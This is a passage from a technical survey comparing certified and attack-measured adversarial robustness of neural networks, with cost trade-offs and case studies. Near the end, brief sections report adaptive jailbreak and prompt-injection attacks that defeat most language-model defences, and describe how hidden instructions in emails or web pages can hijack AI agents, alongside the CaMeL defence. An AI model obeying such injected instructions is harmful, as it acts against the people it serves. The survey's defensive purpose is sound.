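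One RobustBench entry gives both certified and observed robustness for a single network. Its developers trained the network with CROWN-IBP, another of the six methods, and proved it robust on 32.24% of the test images. Under AutoAttack it still classifies 32.64% correctly, so the gap is 0.4 percentage points.

LipNeXt, the billion-parameter Lipschitz design, has the highest certified ℓ2 scores here. Its 512-million-parameter version, trained with synthetic images, certifies 81.7% of CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255. On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate two-billion-parameter network for each of two radii and certified 41.2% at 36/255 and 22.4% at 1.0. RobustBench has no matching observed scores, because its CIFAR-10 list for ℓ2 uses a radius of 0.5 and its ImageNet list uses ℓ∞.

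LipNeXt's own gap still has an upper limit. A model's accuracy under attack cannot exceed its accuracy on unaltered images, because the attacker can always leave an image unchanged. LipNeXt classifies 92.7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, so its observed accuracy under attack exceeds its certified accuracy by at most 11.0 points at 36/255.

| Dataset, norm and radius | Certified (%) | Observed (%) | Model |
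|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 35.4 | 73.7 | Two models, the best of each kind |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 35.4 | 36.0 | MTL-IBP |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 32.2 | 32.6 | CROWN-IBP, on RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 64.4 | 67.7 | MTL-IBP |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 | 54.3 | 64.8 | Local Lipschitz bound of Huang et al. |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 | 81.7 | At most 92.7 | LipNeXt |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 36/255 | 41.2 | At most 57.0 | LipNeXt |
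| ImageNet, ℓ2 1.0 | 22.4 | At most 41.0 | LipNeXt |

Randomized smoothing certifies more of ImageNet at a radius of 1.0, up to 52.4% in Sun, Mao and Vechev's experiments, but the guarantee holds only with a stated probability.

### Most of the headline gap lies between models

Mao, Balauca and Vechev also trained their seven-layer network adversarially, which means training it on adversarial examples instead of bounds. The better of their two adversarial methods, EDAC, kept 42.48% of the images correct under attack at 8/255. With that figure, the headline gap splits into three parts:

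73.71 − 35.41 = (73.71 − 42.48) + (42.48 − 36.02) + (36.02 − 35.41)

= 31.23 + 6.46 + 0.61

The first 31.23 points of the gap are the difference between the leader and a small network that also had adversarial training. The leader is much larger and was trained on far more images. The small network lost another 6.46 points under attack when the researchers trained it for certification instead. Only 0.61 points come from images that neither the attacks nor the verifier could settle.

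How much of the 31 points is due to certification is debatable. A bigger certified network would recover most of them if certified training gained as much from size and data as adversarial training does, but the evidence suggests that interval-based training does not. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) doubled the width of a seven-layer network of this type. Certified accuracy at 8/255 rose from 34.1% to 35.0% with one training method and fell from 34.2% to 34.0% with another.

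Lipschitz networks gain more. For a LipNeXt network with 256 million parameters, adding synthetic images raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 from 73.2% to 79.2%, and doubling the size raised it further, to 81.7%.

The gap can also be very large for a model that was not trained for certification. The seven-layer network in *CTBENCH*, trained with PGD adversarial training at 2/255, stayed correct under attack on 72.41% of the images, more than any of the certified networks. The verifier ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of the first ten test images and certified none of them, so *CTBENCH* reports a certified accuracy of about zero. Ten images are a small sample. If the true rate were as high as 26%, the verifier would still certify none of the ten about one time in twenty. Even so, the gap for this network is at least several tens of percentage points.

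### How far the certificates fall short

Comparing the certified and attack radii for the same input shows a certificate's slack more directly than comparing accuracies. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, by Jie Zhang and Natalie Frank, makes this comparison for a smoothed model that estimates how far a handwritten digit has been rotated. Because the model outputs a number rather than a class, the certificate gives a lower bound on how much an attacker must change the image to move the prediction by more than 10 degrees.

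Zhang and Frank certified 100 images and used PGD to search for the smallest change that moved the prediction too far. The search succeeded on 82 images, where the attack radius averaged 3.41 times the certified radius. The median ratio was 3.48, so a few extreme images do not explain the average.

On the other 18 images, PGD found no adversarial examples up to its search limit of 5.0. Zhang and Frank left these images out of the average, which makes the overall gap look smaller than it was. The averages they report imply that the certified radii of these images were about 0.2, so their ratios were around 25 or more. Including them would raise the average ratio to at least 7.

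Part of the ratio may arise because the attack misses smaller perturbations that would succeed, but there is some evidence that certificates of this kind can be very loose. A version that uses only the mean and variance of the model's noisy outputs certified an average radius of 0.090. Adding the steepness of the smoothed prediction raised this to 0.210. Zhang and Frank chose the best noise level for each version, so the two averages come from different smoothed models, and the tighter proof may not account for the whole increase.

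The attack also succeeded inside the certified radius on two images, in one case at 39% of that radius. These certificates hold only with a stated probability, and their confidence intervals rely on a large-sample approximation, so some failures are expected.

The gap may be smaller for classification. In Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's ImageNet test, attacks within twice the certified radius succeeded on 53% of the images.

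Lipschitz networks can also have fairly tight bounds if engineers design them for it. Delattre and colleagues multiplied the layer constants of LiResNet, a Lipschitz network they had trained on noisy images, and got a bound of 6. The steepest slope they found near actual inputs was 4.8, so the bound was at most about 1.25 times the true constant there. When they trained the network without noise, the bound was 37 and the steepest slope they found was 22.

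#### HyCAS and the problem of mixed norms

In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) try to narrow the gap from both sides with HyCAS, a design that combines layers that have limited Lipschitz constants with random noise inside the network. They plot its certified accuracy and accuracy under attack for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. At small perturbations, accuracy under attack is well above certified accuracy, which they attribute to conservative certificates. The gap widens at large perturbations, which they attribute to a mismatch of norms.

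Throughout the comparison, the certificates are for ℓ2 perturbations and the attacks use ℓ∞ perturbations. On chest X-rays, for example, HyCAS has a certified accuracy of 61.9% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and an accuracy of 86.9% under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Neither perturbation set contains the other, so the 25-point difference does not measure how loose the certificate is.

The certificates themselves also warrant caution. The paper states that a network of stacked HyCAS blocks has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2, but it also describes a component of each block that can double the constant. Multiplying the constants of ten such components gives 1,024. Some reported radii are as large as 2.0 with σ = 0.25, eight times the noise level. The smoothing formula of Cohen and colleagues cannot certify a radius that large with any practical number of samples, so these radii appear to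 depend on the claimed Lipschitz bound of 2.

The comparison with standard smoothing also looks wrong. Dhar and colleagues list its certified accuracy on ImageNet as 0% at a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.25, but Cohen and colleagues reported 49% in that setting.

### How far observed scores have fallen

Observed accuracy can only fall as attacks improve. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference that year. Adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of each defence, broke six completely and one partly.

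AutoAttack has since made this kind of failure easier to detect. The four published defences at the bottom of RobustBench classify between 89% and 94% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but under AutoAttack their accuracy falls to between 0.00% and 1.35%.

AutoAttack can also be too weak, particularly against unusual designs. RobustBench lists several models that lost further accuracy to a stronger attack:

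| Defence | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Under the best known attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, added to the current leader | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| MeanSparse, added to another network | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| Stable neural ODE | 71.28 | 64.20 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50 | 7.40 |

MeanSparse adds an operation to a network after adversarial training. It raised the leading network's accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.6 points, which would put it in first place, but slightly lowered its accuracy under the stronger attack. For k-Winners-Take-All, the leaderboard also cites an adaptive evaluation in which a different network with the same defence had 0.16% accuracy.

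Ordinary adversarially trained networks have held up much better. For about a dozen of them, RobustBench lists results from an additional attack that the original developers ran alongside AutoAttack, and this attack lowered their scores by at most 0.13 points. Several years of attacks have reduced their measured accuracy only slightly further, but this does not rule out a stronger attack that would reduce it more.

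Defences for language models have fared worse. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero.

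The attack's share of a gap can therefore range from a fraction of a point to nearly the whole of it.

### What certified training costs

On the seven-layer network, certified training left a very small gap but greatly reduced accuracy. With ordinary training, the network classifies 91.27% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. With EDAC at 8/255 it scores 78.95%, with MTL-IBP 54.28%, and with pure interval training 48.51%.

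Mao, Müller and colleagues explain how interval bounds lose accuracy. Consider two linear layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, where every input can vary by up to ε. An input can affect an output through each unit in between, and some of these routes may raise the output while others lower it, so their effects partly cancel. The exact output range accounts for this cancellation because it depends on the absolute values of the entries of the product W₂W₁. Interval bounds take the absolute values of each matrix before multiplying, so the effects of all the routes add up without cancelling.

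The *tightness* of the interval bounds is the width of the exact range divided by the width of the interval. It is one half for the pair of layers in an earlier section that each turned (a, b) into (a + b, a − b). It reaches 1 only if, for every input and output, increasing the input moves the output in the same direction along every route between them.

Under this restriction, if the combined matrix is d × d and no zero weights interfere, the designer can freely choose the signs of only 2d − 1 of its d² entries. For d = 100, that is 199 out of 10,000. Those choices determine the other signs, even if different signs would fit the data better.

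Untrained networks are far from meeting this condition. For two linear layers with random weights and 500 units between them, Mao, Müller and colleagues calculate an expected tightness of 0.056, and it falls exponentially with depth. Interval training increases tightness because the loss is computed from the interval bounds, and the network can reduce it by avoiding cancellation. They prove this for linear networks under certain assumptions, and their experiments show the same effect in ReLU networks.

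They also compared training methods on a four-layer network for CIFAR-10. SABR applies interval bounds only to a small box around an adversarial example, and IBP-R uses them as a light penalty during adversarial training. (The accuracies for IBP-R come from its original publication.)

| Training | Radius | Tightness | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
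| PGD | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2 | Not reported |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2 | 62.0 |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6 | 57.7 |
| Full intervals | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0 | 51.3 |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3 | Not reported |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4 | 27.9 |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2 | 31.2 |
| Full intervals | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2 | 31.0 |

At each radius, networks with tighter interval bounds have lower accuracy on unaltered images. At 2/255 they also have lower certified accuracy. Networks do not need tight interval bounds at this radius because the verifier uses more precise methods after training, which can make up for much of the looseness in the intervals. At 8/255 the verifier depends more on tight interval bounds, and it certifies more images for the networks that have them.

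Mao, Müller and colleagues trained the seven-layer network with SABR at 2/255 and found that shrinking the box reduced tightness but raised both standard and certified accuracy. Certified accuracy kept rising until the box was 0.4 times its full size, by which point tightness had fallen below one half. Full interval training therefore loses more accuracy than certification requires.

#### Why tighter bounds do not always train better networks

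Many attempts to train with a more precise relaxation than intervals produced lower certified accuracy than plain intervals, even though a more precise relaxation overstates the danger less and so restricts the network less. Jovanović and colleagues named this puzzle in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2022). Mao, Müller and colleagues summarize the answer by saying that more precise bounds lead to harder optimization problems.

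Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, and each step relies on the loss changing smoothly. Interval bounds change continuously with the weights, but the bounds from some tighter relaxations can jump. For a ReLU with input z and output h, a common rule for the lower line is to use h ≥ 0 if the input range extends further below zero than above it, and h ≥ z otherwise. This rule gives a lowest output of 0 for a range from −1.01 to 1, but −0.99 for a range from −0.99 to 1. A tiny change in the weights can therefore move the bound by almost 1, and the gradient the optimizer uses does not reflect the jump.

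The paradox that looser bounds can train better networks is weaker in careful comparisons. CROWN-IBP uses intervals inside the network and a linear relaxation for the final scores, so its bounds are tighter than pure intervals. In *CTBENCH*, it certified 57.1% of CIFAR-10 at 2/255, compared with 56.0% for intervals, and 22.1% of Tiny-ImageNet at 1/255, compared with 19.8%. Intervals did clearly better only on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 35.3% against 32.6%. A tighter bound can therefore help training, but its tightness alone does not predict whether it will.

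### What exact verification can settle

A complete verifier can show whether the certificate or the attack is closer to a network's true robust accuracy. In 2019, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake used one to compute the exact robust accuracy of a network that classifies handwritten digits. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, they found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved all the others robust. Across the networks they tested, their verifier certified more images than earlier certifiers and found adversarial examples that a strong gradient-based attack had missed, so the true robust accuracy was between the earlier certified and attack-based estimates.

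For the digit network that Salman, Yang and colleagues tested in their work on relaxations, the observed accuracy under PGD was closer to the true robust accuracy than the certified accuracy was. Proofs from the exact solver show that the true robust accuracy was at least 27 points above what the tightest relaxation certified and at most 18.5 points below the accuracy under PGD.

For networks with certified training, the gap between certified and observed robustness is small. The verifier in *CTBENCH* searches for adversarial examples as well as proofs, and it is complete if given unlimited time. With pure interval training at 8/255, 35.28% of the images were provably robust and 35.48% were still classified correctly under attack, which left 0.2% unresolved. With MTL-IBP at 2/255, where the bounds are looser, 3.3% were unresolved.

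Exact verification reveals least about the networks with the highest observed accuracy. In *CTBENCH*, the verifier ran out of time on every image it tried with the adversarially trained networks, so nobody knows how much of their observed accuracy is real. Giving current verifiers more time is unlikely to help much. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) cites the report on the 2025 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which had also won every edition since 2021, solved the vast majority of its successful cases within five minutes, and the number of solved cases levelled off after that.

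Exact verifiers also make mistakes. The 2025 competition showed that the same check could give different results on different hardware, because computers round numbers differently. Le and Cao also cite a benchmark of rounding errors on which 3% of the tools' verdicts were wrong. Even a fraction of that error rate would matter for a network whose attack and proof results differ by only 0.2 points.

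### Variation between training seeds

Another source of error in comparisons of certified accuracy is the seed, a number that determines the random initial weights and the random order of the training examples. Le and Cao trained ten copies of a small network on handwritten digits, each with a different seed. They stopped training each copy when it reached 99.4% accuracy, then ran α,β-CROWN on the same 100 test images for every copy, with a limit of five minutes per image.

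The copies were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points. At a radius of 0.007, their certified accuracy averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points, and differed by as much as 83 points between copies. On a second task, detecting frost in photographs of the Martian surface, the standard deviation of certified accuracy ranged from 4.9 to 11.8 points, depending on the radius.

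The largest figures are partly due to the radii at which Le and Cao measured. Average certified accuracy on the digits fell from 81.6% at a radius of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 points for each 0.001. At that rate, a standard deviation of 28.9 points corresponds very roughly to a difference of 0.001 in the certified radii, or a seventh of their size. Some networks seem to have larger certified radii across the digit images in general, since copies that did well on one half of the images nearly always did well on the other half (the correlation was at least 0.966). On the Mars photographs the correlation was as low as 0.311, so a seed that does well there may do so only on particular images.

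Le and Cao compare these standard deviations with the largest improvements reported in 11 papers on certified robustness, which range from 2.04 to 9.85 points. None of the papers gives confidence intervals. Le and Cao conclude that such improvements are likely unconvincing.

The evidence does not quite support that conclusion for the methods in those papers. Le and Cao's networks had ordinary training, which does nothing to make certification easier, and their certified accuracy also depends on how quickly the verifier happens to finish. The LipNeXt experiments suggest that networks with certified training vary much less. Hu and colleagues trained five networks of increasing width on 400 ImageNet classes, and certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 rose with each increase in width, from 22.9% to 24.5%, 26.2%, 28.2% and 30.0%. If the networks differed only by luck, the chance of this order would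 be 1 in 120, and random variation of 10 points or more would rarely produce such even steps.

Smaller improvements are more doubtful, and differences in tuning are as much of a problem as seeds. In the original publications, MTL-IBP led pure interval training by 0.52 points on handwritten digits at a radius of 0.3. When Mao, Balauca and Vechev tuned both methods with equal care, the lead shrank to 0.10 points. On CIFAR-10, it shrank from 0.47 points to 0.13 at 8/255, and from 10.4 points to 8.4 at 2/255. The 8.4-point lead is too large to attribute so easily to tuning or seeds.

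Observed scores have the same problem. Dhar and colleagues trained each model with five seeds. Under AutoAttack on chest X-rays, HyCAS scored 86.9% and the best alternative scored 84.5%. Each had a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, as large as the difference between the two scores.

A certificate holds regardless of the training seed because it is a proof about one finished network and one input. But a network retrained with the same method may have a different certified accuracy from the published one, so anyone who retrains a network has to certify it again.

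## When is a loose guarantee worth more than high observed robustness?

Training a network for certification usually lowers its accuracy. In return, no future attack within the perturbation set can push its accuracy below a known figure. Whether this is a good trade depends on how likely a better attack is, how often attackers alter the inputs, and how much harm the resulting errors would do.

### A worked choice

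Suppose an engineer has to choose between two classifiers. All the figures are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered inputs | 78% | 92% |
| Accuracy under known attacks | At least 60% (proved) | 75% (observed) |
| Accuracy if someone finds a better attack | At least 60% | 10% |

Let q be the probability that someone finds the better attack while the model is in use. Model B's expected accuracy under attack, in per cent, is then

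75(1 − q) + 10q = 75 − 65q

This falls below A's 60% when q exceeds 15/65, or about 23%. The true threshold may be lower, because 60% is only a lower bound for A. If A kept 65%, the threshold would be 10/65, or about 15%.

Most systems also receive many unaltered inputs, and B is more accurate on those. Let a be the share of inputs that attackers alter. With q = 0.5, A's overall accuracy is 78 − 18a and B's is 92 − 49.5a, so A is more accurate overall only if attackers alter more than 44% of the inputs.

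Errors under attack may also cost more than ordinary ones. If each costs C times as much, A has the lower expected cost when

a / (1 − a) > 14 / (C(65q − 15))

The 14 is B's lead on unaltered inputs, and 65q − 15 is A's expected lead under attack, both in percentage points. The formula applies only when q is above 23%. Below that, B is expected to make fewer errors under attack as well, so A never has the lower expected cost.

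| Probability of a better attack | Share of attacked inputs needed, equal costs | Share needed, errors under attack cost 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | A never wins | A never wins |
| 25% | 92% | 10% |
| 50% | 44% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 24% | 0.3% |

High stakes therefore favour the guarantee only if a better attack is reasonably likely. At q = 0.2, making errors under attack a thousand times more harmful would strengthen the case for B.

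The exception is when harm grows faster than the number of errors. At q = 0.2, B's expected accuracy under attack is 62%, but there is a one in five chance that the accuracy will be only 10%. A hospital might cope with errors on 40% of tampered scans but be overwhelmed by errors on 90%. It could reasonably prefer A even though A is expected to make slightly more errors.

### Choosing the best worst case

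Another way to decide is to choose the model whose worst outcome is better, a rule decision theorists call maximin. Model A's worst accuracy is 60% and B's is 10%, so the rule selects A whatever the value of q.

The rule works poorly when q is tiny. If the chance of a better attack were one in a million, choosing A would give up 14 points of accuracy on unaltered inputs and 15 points under attack to guard against something that will almost certainly never happen.

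Maximin makes more sense against an opponent with the time and motive to keep searching for attacks. Such an opponent pushes q toward 1, and if attacks are also frequent or harmful enough, the expected-cost calculation leads to the same choice. The rule is also defensible when nobody can estimate q. Past results give only a rough idea of q, since adaptive attacks have broken many published defences but ordinary adversarially trained networks have lost little accuracy.

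### The same calculation with measured accuracies

Results for CIFAR-10 show how much the choice depends on the radius. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the certified network MTL-IBP classifies 54.3% of unaltered images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 35.4%. The RobustBench leader scores 93.7% on unaltered images and 73.7% under attack. We assume that a better attack would reduce the leader to 10%, the accuracy expected from guessing among ten classes.

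The certified network is then better under attack only if q exceeds 0.6. Even at q = 0.75, it is the better choice overall only if attackers alter at least 81% of the inputs. That threshold falls to 4% if errors under attack do 100 times as much harm as other errors, but few applications meet these conditions.

At an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, the guarantee sacrifices much less accuracy on unaltered images. LipNeXt classifies 92.7% of them correctly, compared with the leader's 93.7%, and has a certified accuracy of 81.7%. The leader's accuracy under attack at this radius cannot exceed 93.7%. On the same assumption about a better attack, LipNeXt would be more accurate under attack once q exceeded 0.14. At q = 0.5, it would be more accurate overall if attackers altered more than about 3% of the inputs.

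The radius is very small, however, and a fall to 10% is less plausible for changes of that size. Engineers also have to ask whether a guarantee covering only such small changes is useful to them.

### Conditions that favour the guarantee

Attackers who adapt after deployment raise q over time. If the chance that someone finds a better attack is 5% each year, the cumulative chance is about 23% after five years and 40% after ten. An aircraft may fly for decades with much the same software, so its designers have to consider attacks that nobody has invented yet. The developers of a spam filter can retrain it within days, so they care about how much damage an attack does before they notice and fix it.

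For the same reason, a guarantee is worth more when failures are irreversible. If a shop's image search returns the wrong shoes, the customer can search again, and the company can replace the model after a run of complaints. If a model causes a mid-air collision, replacing it afterwards can't undo the harm.

The guarantee is also worth more when physical limits determine the perturbation set. If a manufacturer specifies a sensor's maximum error, engineers can certify the model for errors up to that size without guessing what an attacker might do. But sensor errors are rarely the worst possible ones. Brau and colleagues point out that small adversarial changes are easy to compute but seldom occur by chance. If the errors are random, testing on many inputs may be enough, unless the permitted failure rate is too low to measure. To show with 95% confidence that failures occur less than once in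 a million inputs, engineers need about three million tests without a failure.

Some proofs about a whole system need a guarantee for one of its parts. Suppose engineers can prove that a vehicle will stop in time if its distance estimate is within two metres of the true distance. To complete the proof, they need a bound on the estimate's error that holds for every possible camera image. Failed attacks can't prove such a bound, however many are tried. Mangal and colleagues cite work on vision-based systems in which more accurate perception led to stronger formal guarantees for the whole system. In that work, models trained for robustness also tended to be more accurate on the inputs where they were robust.

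Finally, a loose guarantee does less harm when a person or another program can handle the inputs it does not cover. Model A is right and certified on 60% of unaltered inputs. Suppose its certifier also passes 5% that it gets wrong. The system then answers 65% of the inputs itself and sends the other 35% to a person. If the person is right on 95% of those, the overall accuracy is

60 + 0.35 × 95 ≈ 93%

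This is slightly higher than B's 92%, but achieving it requires enough staff to examine a third of the inputs, and attackers can increase the staff's workload by making the check fail. B could also refer its low-confidence inputs to staff, but an attacker may be able to make B give a wrong answer with high confidence.

### Conditions that favour observed robustness

High observed robustness is the better choice when attacks are rare, errors are easy to correct, and developers can replace a broken model quickly. It is also better when the certified accuracy is so low that the uncertified model would probably do better even after a new attack, as in the comparison at 8/255.

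A guarantee for a small network is of little use if the task needs a large one that nobody can certify. A fallback also has to respond in time, which a person in a moving vehicle often cannot do. If attackers can make changes outside the perturbation set, the proof may not cover the attacks that matter most.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) advises an aircraft how to turn, climb or descend when another comes too close. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance, but the raw table takes up hundreds of gigabytes, and a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. A small neural network can reproduce most of the table, but a wrong answer could send the aircraft toward the other one.

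Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, correct these errors without making the network robust. They run the network on every entry in the table and store the correct advice wherever the network gets it wrong. In flight, the system checks these exceptions first and uses the network only if it finds no match.

They built this for two simplified, open-source systems:

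| | Horizontal advice | Vertical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations checked per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Situations the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for networks and exceptions | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |
| Training time on one workstation | About 77 hours | About 269 hours |

On the workstation, the combined system answers in under 60 microseconds, and the aircraft needs only one update per second.

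Christensen and colleagues can test every entry, so their proof is tight. A worse network would still give the right answers, but it would need a longer list of exceptions. The guarantee therefore requires extra memory instead of reducing accuracy.

The proof covers only the situations in the table. In flight, the system rounds the actual situation to the nearest entry, and the proof does not establish how good the advice is between entries. The horizontal version also fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of a full horizontal system would have about 1.2 billion situations, and they warn that storing its exceptions would take far more memory.

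An earlier design, which Christensen and colleagues also describe, covered whole regions instead of single points. Its developers divided a reduced set of situations into 304,000 boxes and tried to prove that the network agreed with the table everywhere in each box. They used a fast, incomplete verifier first, then tried exact solvers on the boxes it left undecided. They added any box for which they could not prove agreement to the exceptions. In the two best configurations, the exceptions took up no more than 162 kilobytes, compared with at least 122 megabytes for the networks.

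A looser verifier would have made the list of exceptions longer, but the advice would have been just as safe. Loose guarantees work best in cases like this, where a correct answer is always available when the proof fails.

Agreement with the table does not by itself prevent collisions, because they depend on how both aircraft move as the advice changes. A closed-loop proof covers these movements over time. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) gives such a proof for the original neural-network versions of the two simplified systems.

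Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, reached the opposite result for networks based on an early version of the system for unmanned aircraft. They found the system unsafe even when they assumed perfect sensors, immediate and ideal manoeuvres, and an intruder that flies straight. Katz and colleagues had proved individual properties of networks for the same system, but those properties were not enough to make the system safe.

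### Vision-based landing

A camera image has too many possible values to check them all. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) tests a verifier on a network that decides whether a runway is visible. The perturbation set consists of homographies, which describe how a flat surface such as a runway looks different when the camera moves. This set is closer to being physically fixed than a ball of pixel changes is.

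To make verification feasible, the researchers shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels. They counted a runway as visible if it covered more than 25 pixels and absent if it covered less than one, and excluded the images in between. Deciding whether a runway is present is also much easier than landing on it, which requires locating it precisely.

For more realistic networks, developers still rely largely on testing. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) reports that the assurance of a neural network often depends mainly on its results on held-out data. It contrasts this with DO-178C, the software standard for commercial aircraft, which states that testing alone cannot show the absence of errors. Developers can add checks that run during flight, such as whether the runway corners the network outputs form a geometrically possible shape. Such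 a check can catch some errors but does not bound how many it misses.

Failures in aircraft landing are severe and the perturbations are partly physical, but current proofs cover only a much simpler task. A guarantee for a small runway detector therefore cannot replace good observed performance in the network that guides the aircraft.

### Network intrusion detection

Network attackers have good reason to study the software that looks for them. They can alter some features of their traffic, such as packet sizes and port numbers, but not others, such as how many bytes a remote server sends back.

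Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, certifies detectors against changes to the features that attackers control directly, which are 14 of the 25 in one dataset. The detectors are language models with eight billion parameters that read a description of each network connection. Li applies the smoothing method of Cohen and colleagues but adds noise only to these attacker-controlled features.

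Li assumes an attacker who can change each of the 14 features by up to 0.05 on a normalized scale, but the certificate limits the ℓ2 size of the whole change. Such a change has an ℓ2 size of at most 0.05 × √14, or about 0.187. At that radius, the two detectors had certified accuracies of 69.4% and 55.0% on this dataset.

Li also tested the detector with 55.0% against attacks designed for a different model. These attacks left 91.4% of its correct answers unchanged. Since the smoothed detector was right about 79% of the time, it still classified roughly 72% of all connections correctly. The gap is therefore about 17 points, instead of the 36 suggested by comparing 91.4% directly with 55.0%. Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed detector might narrow the gap further.

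Restricting the noise to the features that attackers control cut the other detector's abstention rate from 68% to 8% of connections, but most of this improvement came from using the same kind of noise in training and certification. When Li also trained a detector with noise on every feature, its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.05 was 57%, compared with 76% for the restricted noise. On another dataset, noise on every feature gave 99% and the restricted noise gave 82%. The restriction makes the guarantee match the attacker's abilities, but it does not always raise certified accuracy.

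Certification is also slow. Li used only 200 noisy copies per connection because each copy requires running the language model. Certifying 120 to 168 connections at three noise levels took one to two hours on a single graphics processor, or very roughly ten seconds per connection at each level. That is much too slow for live traffic on a busy network, though it might be fast enough for a second look at suspicious connections.

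Intrusion detection meets the condition about adapting attackers but fails others. Most traffic is harmless, so errors on unaltered inputs dominate. Suppose one connection in 100,000 is an attack. In the invented example with q = 0.5, Model A would then be the better choice only if an error under attack cost more than about 80,000 times as much as an ordinary one. A successful break-in could cost that much more than a false alarm, but a detector is seldom a network's only protection, so a missed attack may not lead to a break-in.

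### Loans, parole and tampered training data

Attackers can also alter a model's training data, which is known as data poisoning. *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (Rosenfeld, 2020) considers decisions such as whether to grant someone a loan or parole. The certificate gives the number of training labels an attacker could have flipped without changing the decision about that person.

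Rosenfeld adds noise to the training labels instead of the input. In principle, this means flipping some labels at random, training a classifier, recording its decision, and repeating this thousands of times. Training a large network that often would take far too long, so Rosenfeld uses a fixed network to turn each case into a list of features and trains only a simple least-squares classifier on top.

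For a given person, this classifier's decision depends on a weighted sum of the training labels,

α₁y₁ + α₂y₂ + … + αₙyₙ

where each label y is 0 or 1 and the weights α depend only on the features. The decision is "yes" if the sum is at least ½. Since the weights do not change when labels flip, each new set of labels requires only a new sum.

Rosenfeld then removes the sampling as well. The noise flips each label independently, so a standard inequality, the Chernoff bound, limits the probability that the noisy sum falls on the wrong side of ½. For a "yes" decision, with noisy labels y′, it states that

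P(Σ αᵢy′ᵢ ≤ ½) ≤ min over t > 0 of e^(t/2) · Π E[e^(−tαᵢy′ᵢ)]

The right-hand side is quick to compute. It may overstate the probability, which makes the certificate smaller, but an unlucky sample can no longer make the certificate wrong.

Rosenfeld tested the method on handwritten 1s and 7s. After an attacker flipped 4% of the training labels, an undefended neural network did worse than guessing, while the smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 75%. The experiment does not show how well the method would work for loans. The guarantee also assumes the attacker has not tampered with the features.

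As Rosenfeld explains, a certified decision that is wrong would have been wrong without the attack too. But the certificate gives a rejected applicant evidence that nobody changed the outcome of their case by flipping up to the stated number of labels, which high average accuracy cannot provide. A lender or parole board also has time to run a slow certifier and can send uncertified cases to a person. These settings suit a loose guarantee well, provided the classifier is accurate and fair enough to use at all.

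### AI agents that resist injected instructions

An AI agent reads emails, web pages and files, and uses tools to act on a person's behalf. An attacker can hide instructions in the text the agent reads. There is no natural set of small changes to certify, because the attacker can write anything.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a system whose guarantee comes from the structure of the software. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another extracts information from untrusted text but cannot use any tools. An ordinary interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a security policy before every action. For example, a policy might forbid sending a confidential file to an address that came from an incoming email.

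Hidden instructions can therefore fool the model that reads them, but they cannot add steps to the program. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test for agents, compared with 84% for an undefended system. FIDES, a Microsoft system from the same year, also labels data and uses the labels to decide which actions to allow.

The guarantee is conservative, since a policy may block a harmless action because its data came from an untrusted source. It also depends on the policies being right, and injected text can still put false statements into a summary. But adaptive attacks have defeated most defences that rely on the language model to recognise hidden instructions, so q is high, and an agent's mistakes can be hard to undo. Losing seven points in completed tasks is reasonable when the agent can send money or private files.

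### What regulators and standards ask for

Regulators use "certification" to mean approving a product, which does not necessarily involve a robustness certificate. None of the main texts requires a mathematical proof that a neural network is robust, but aviation guidance comes closest.

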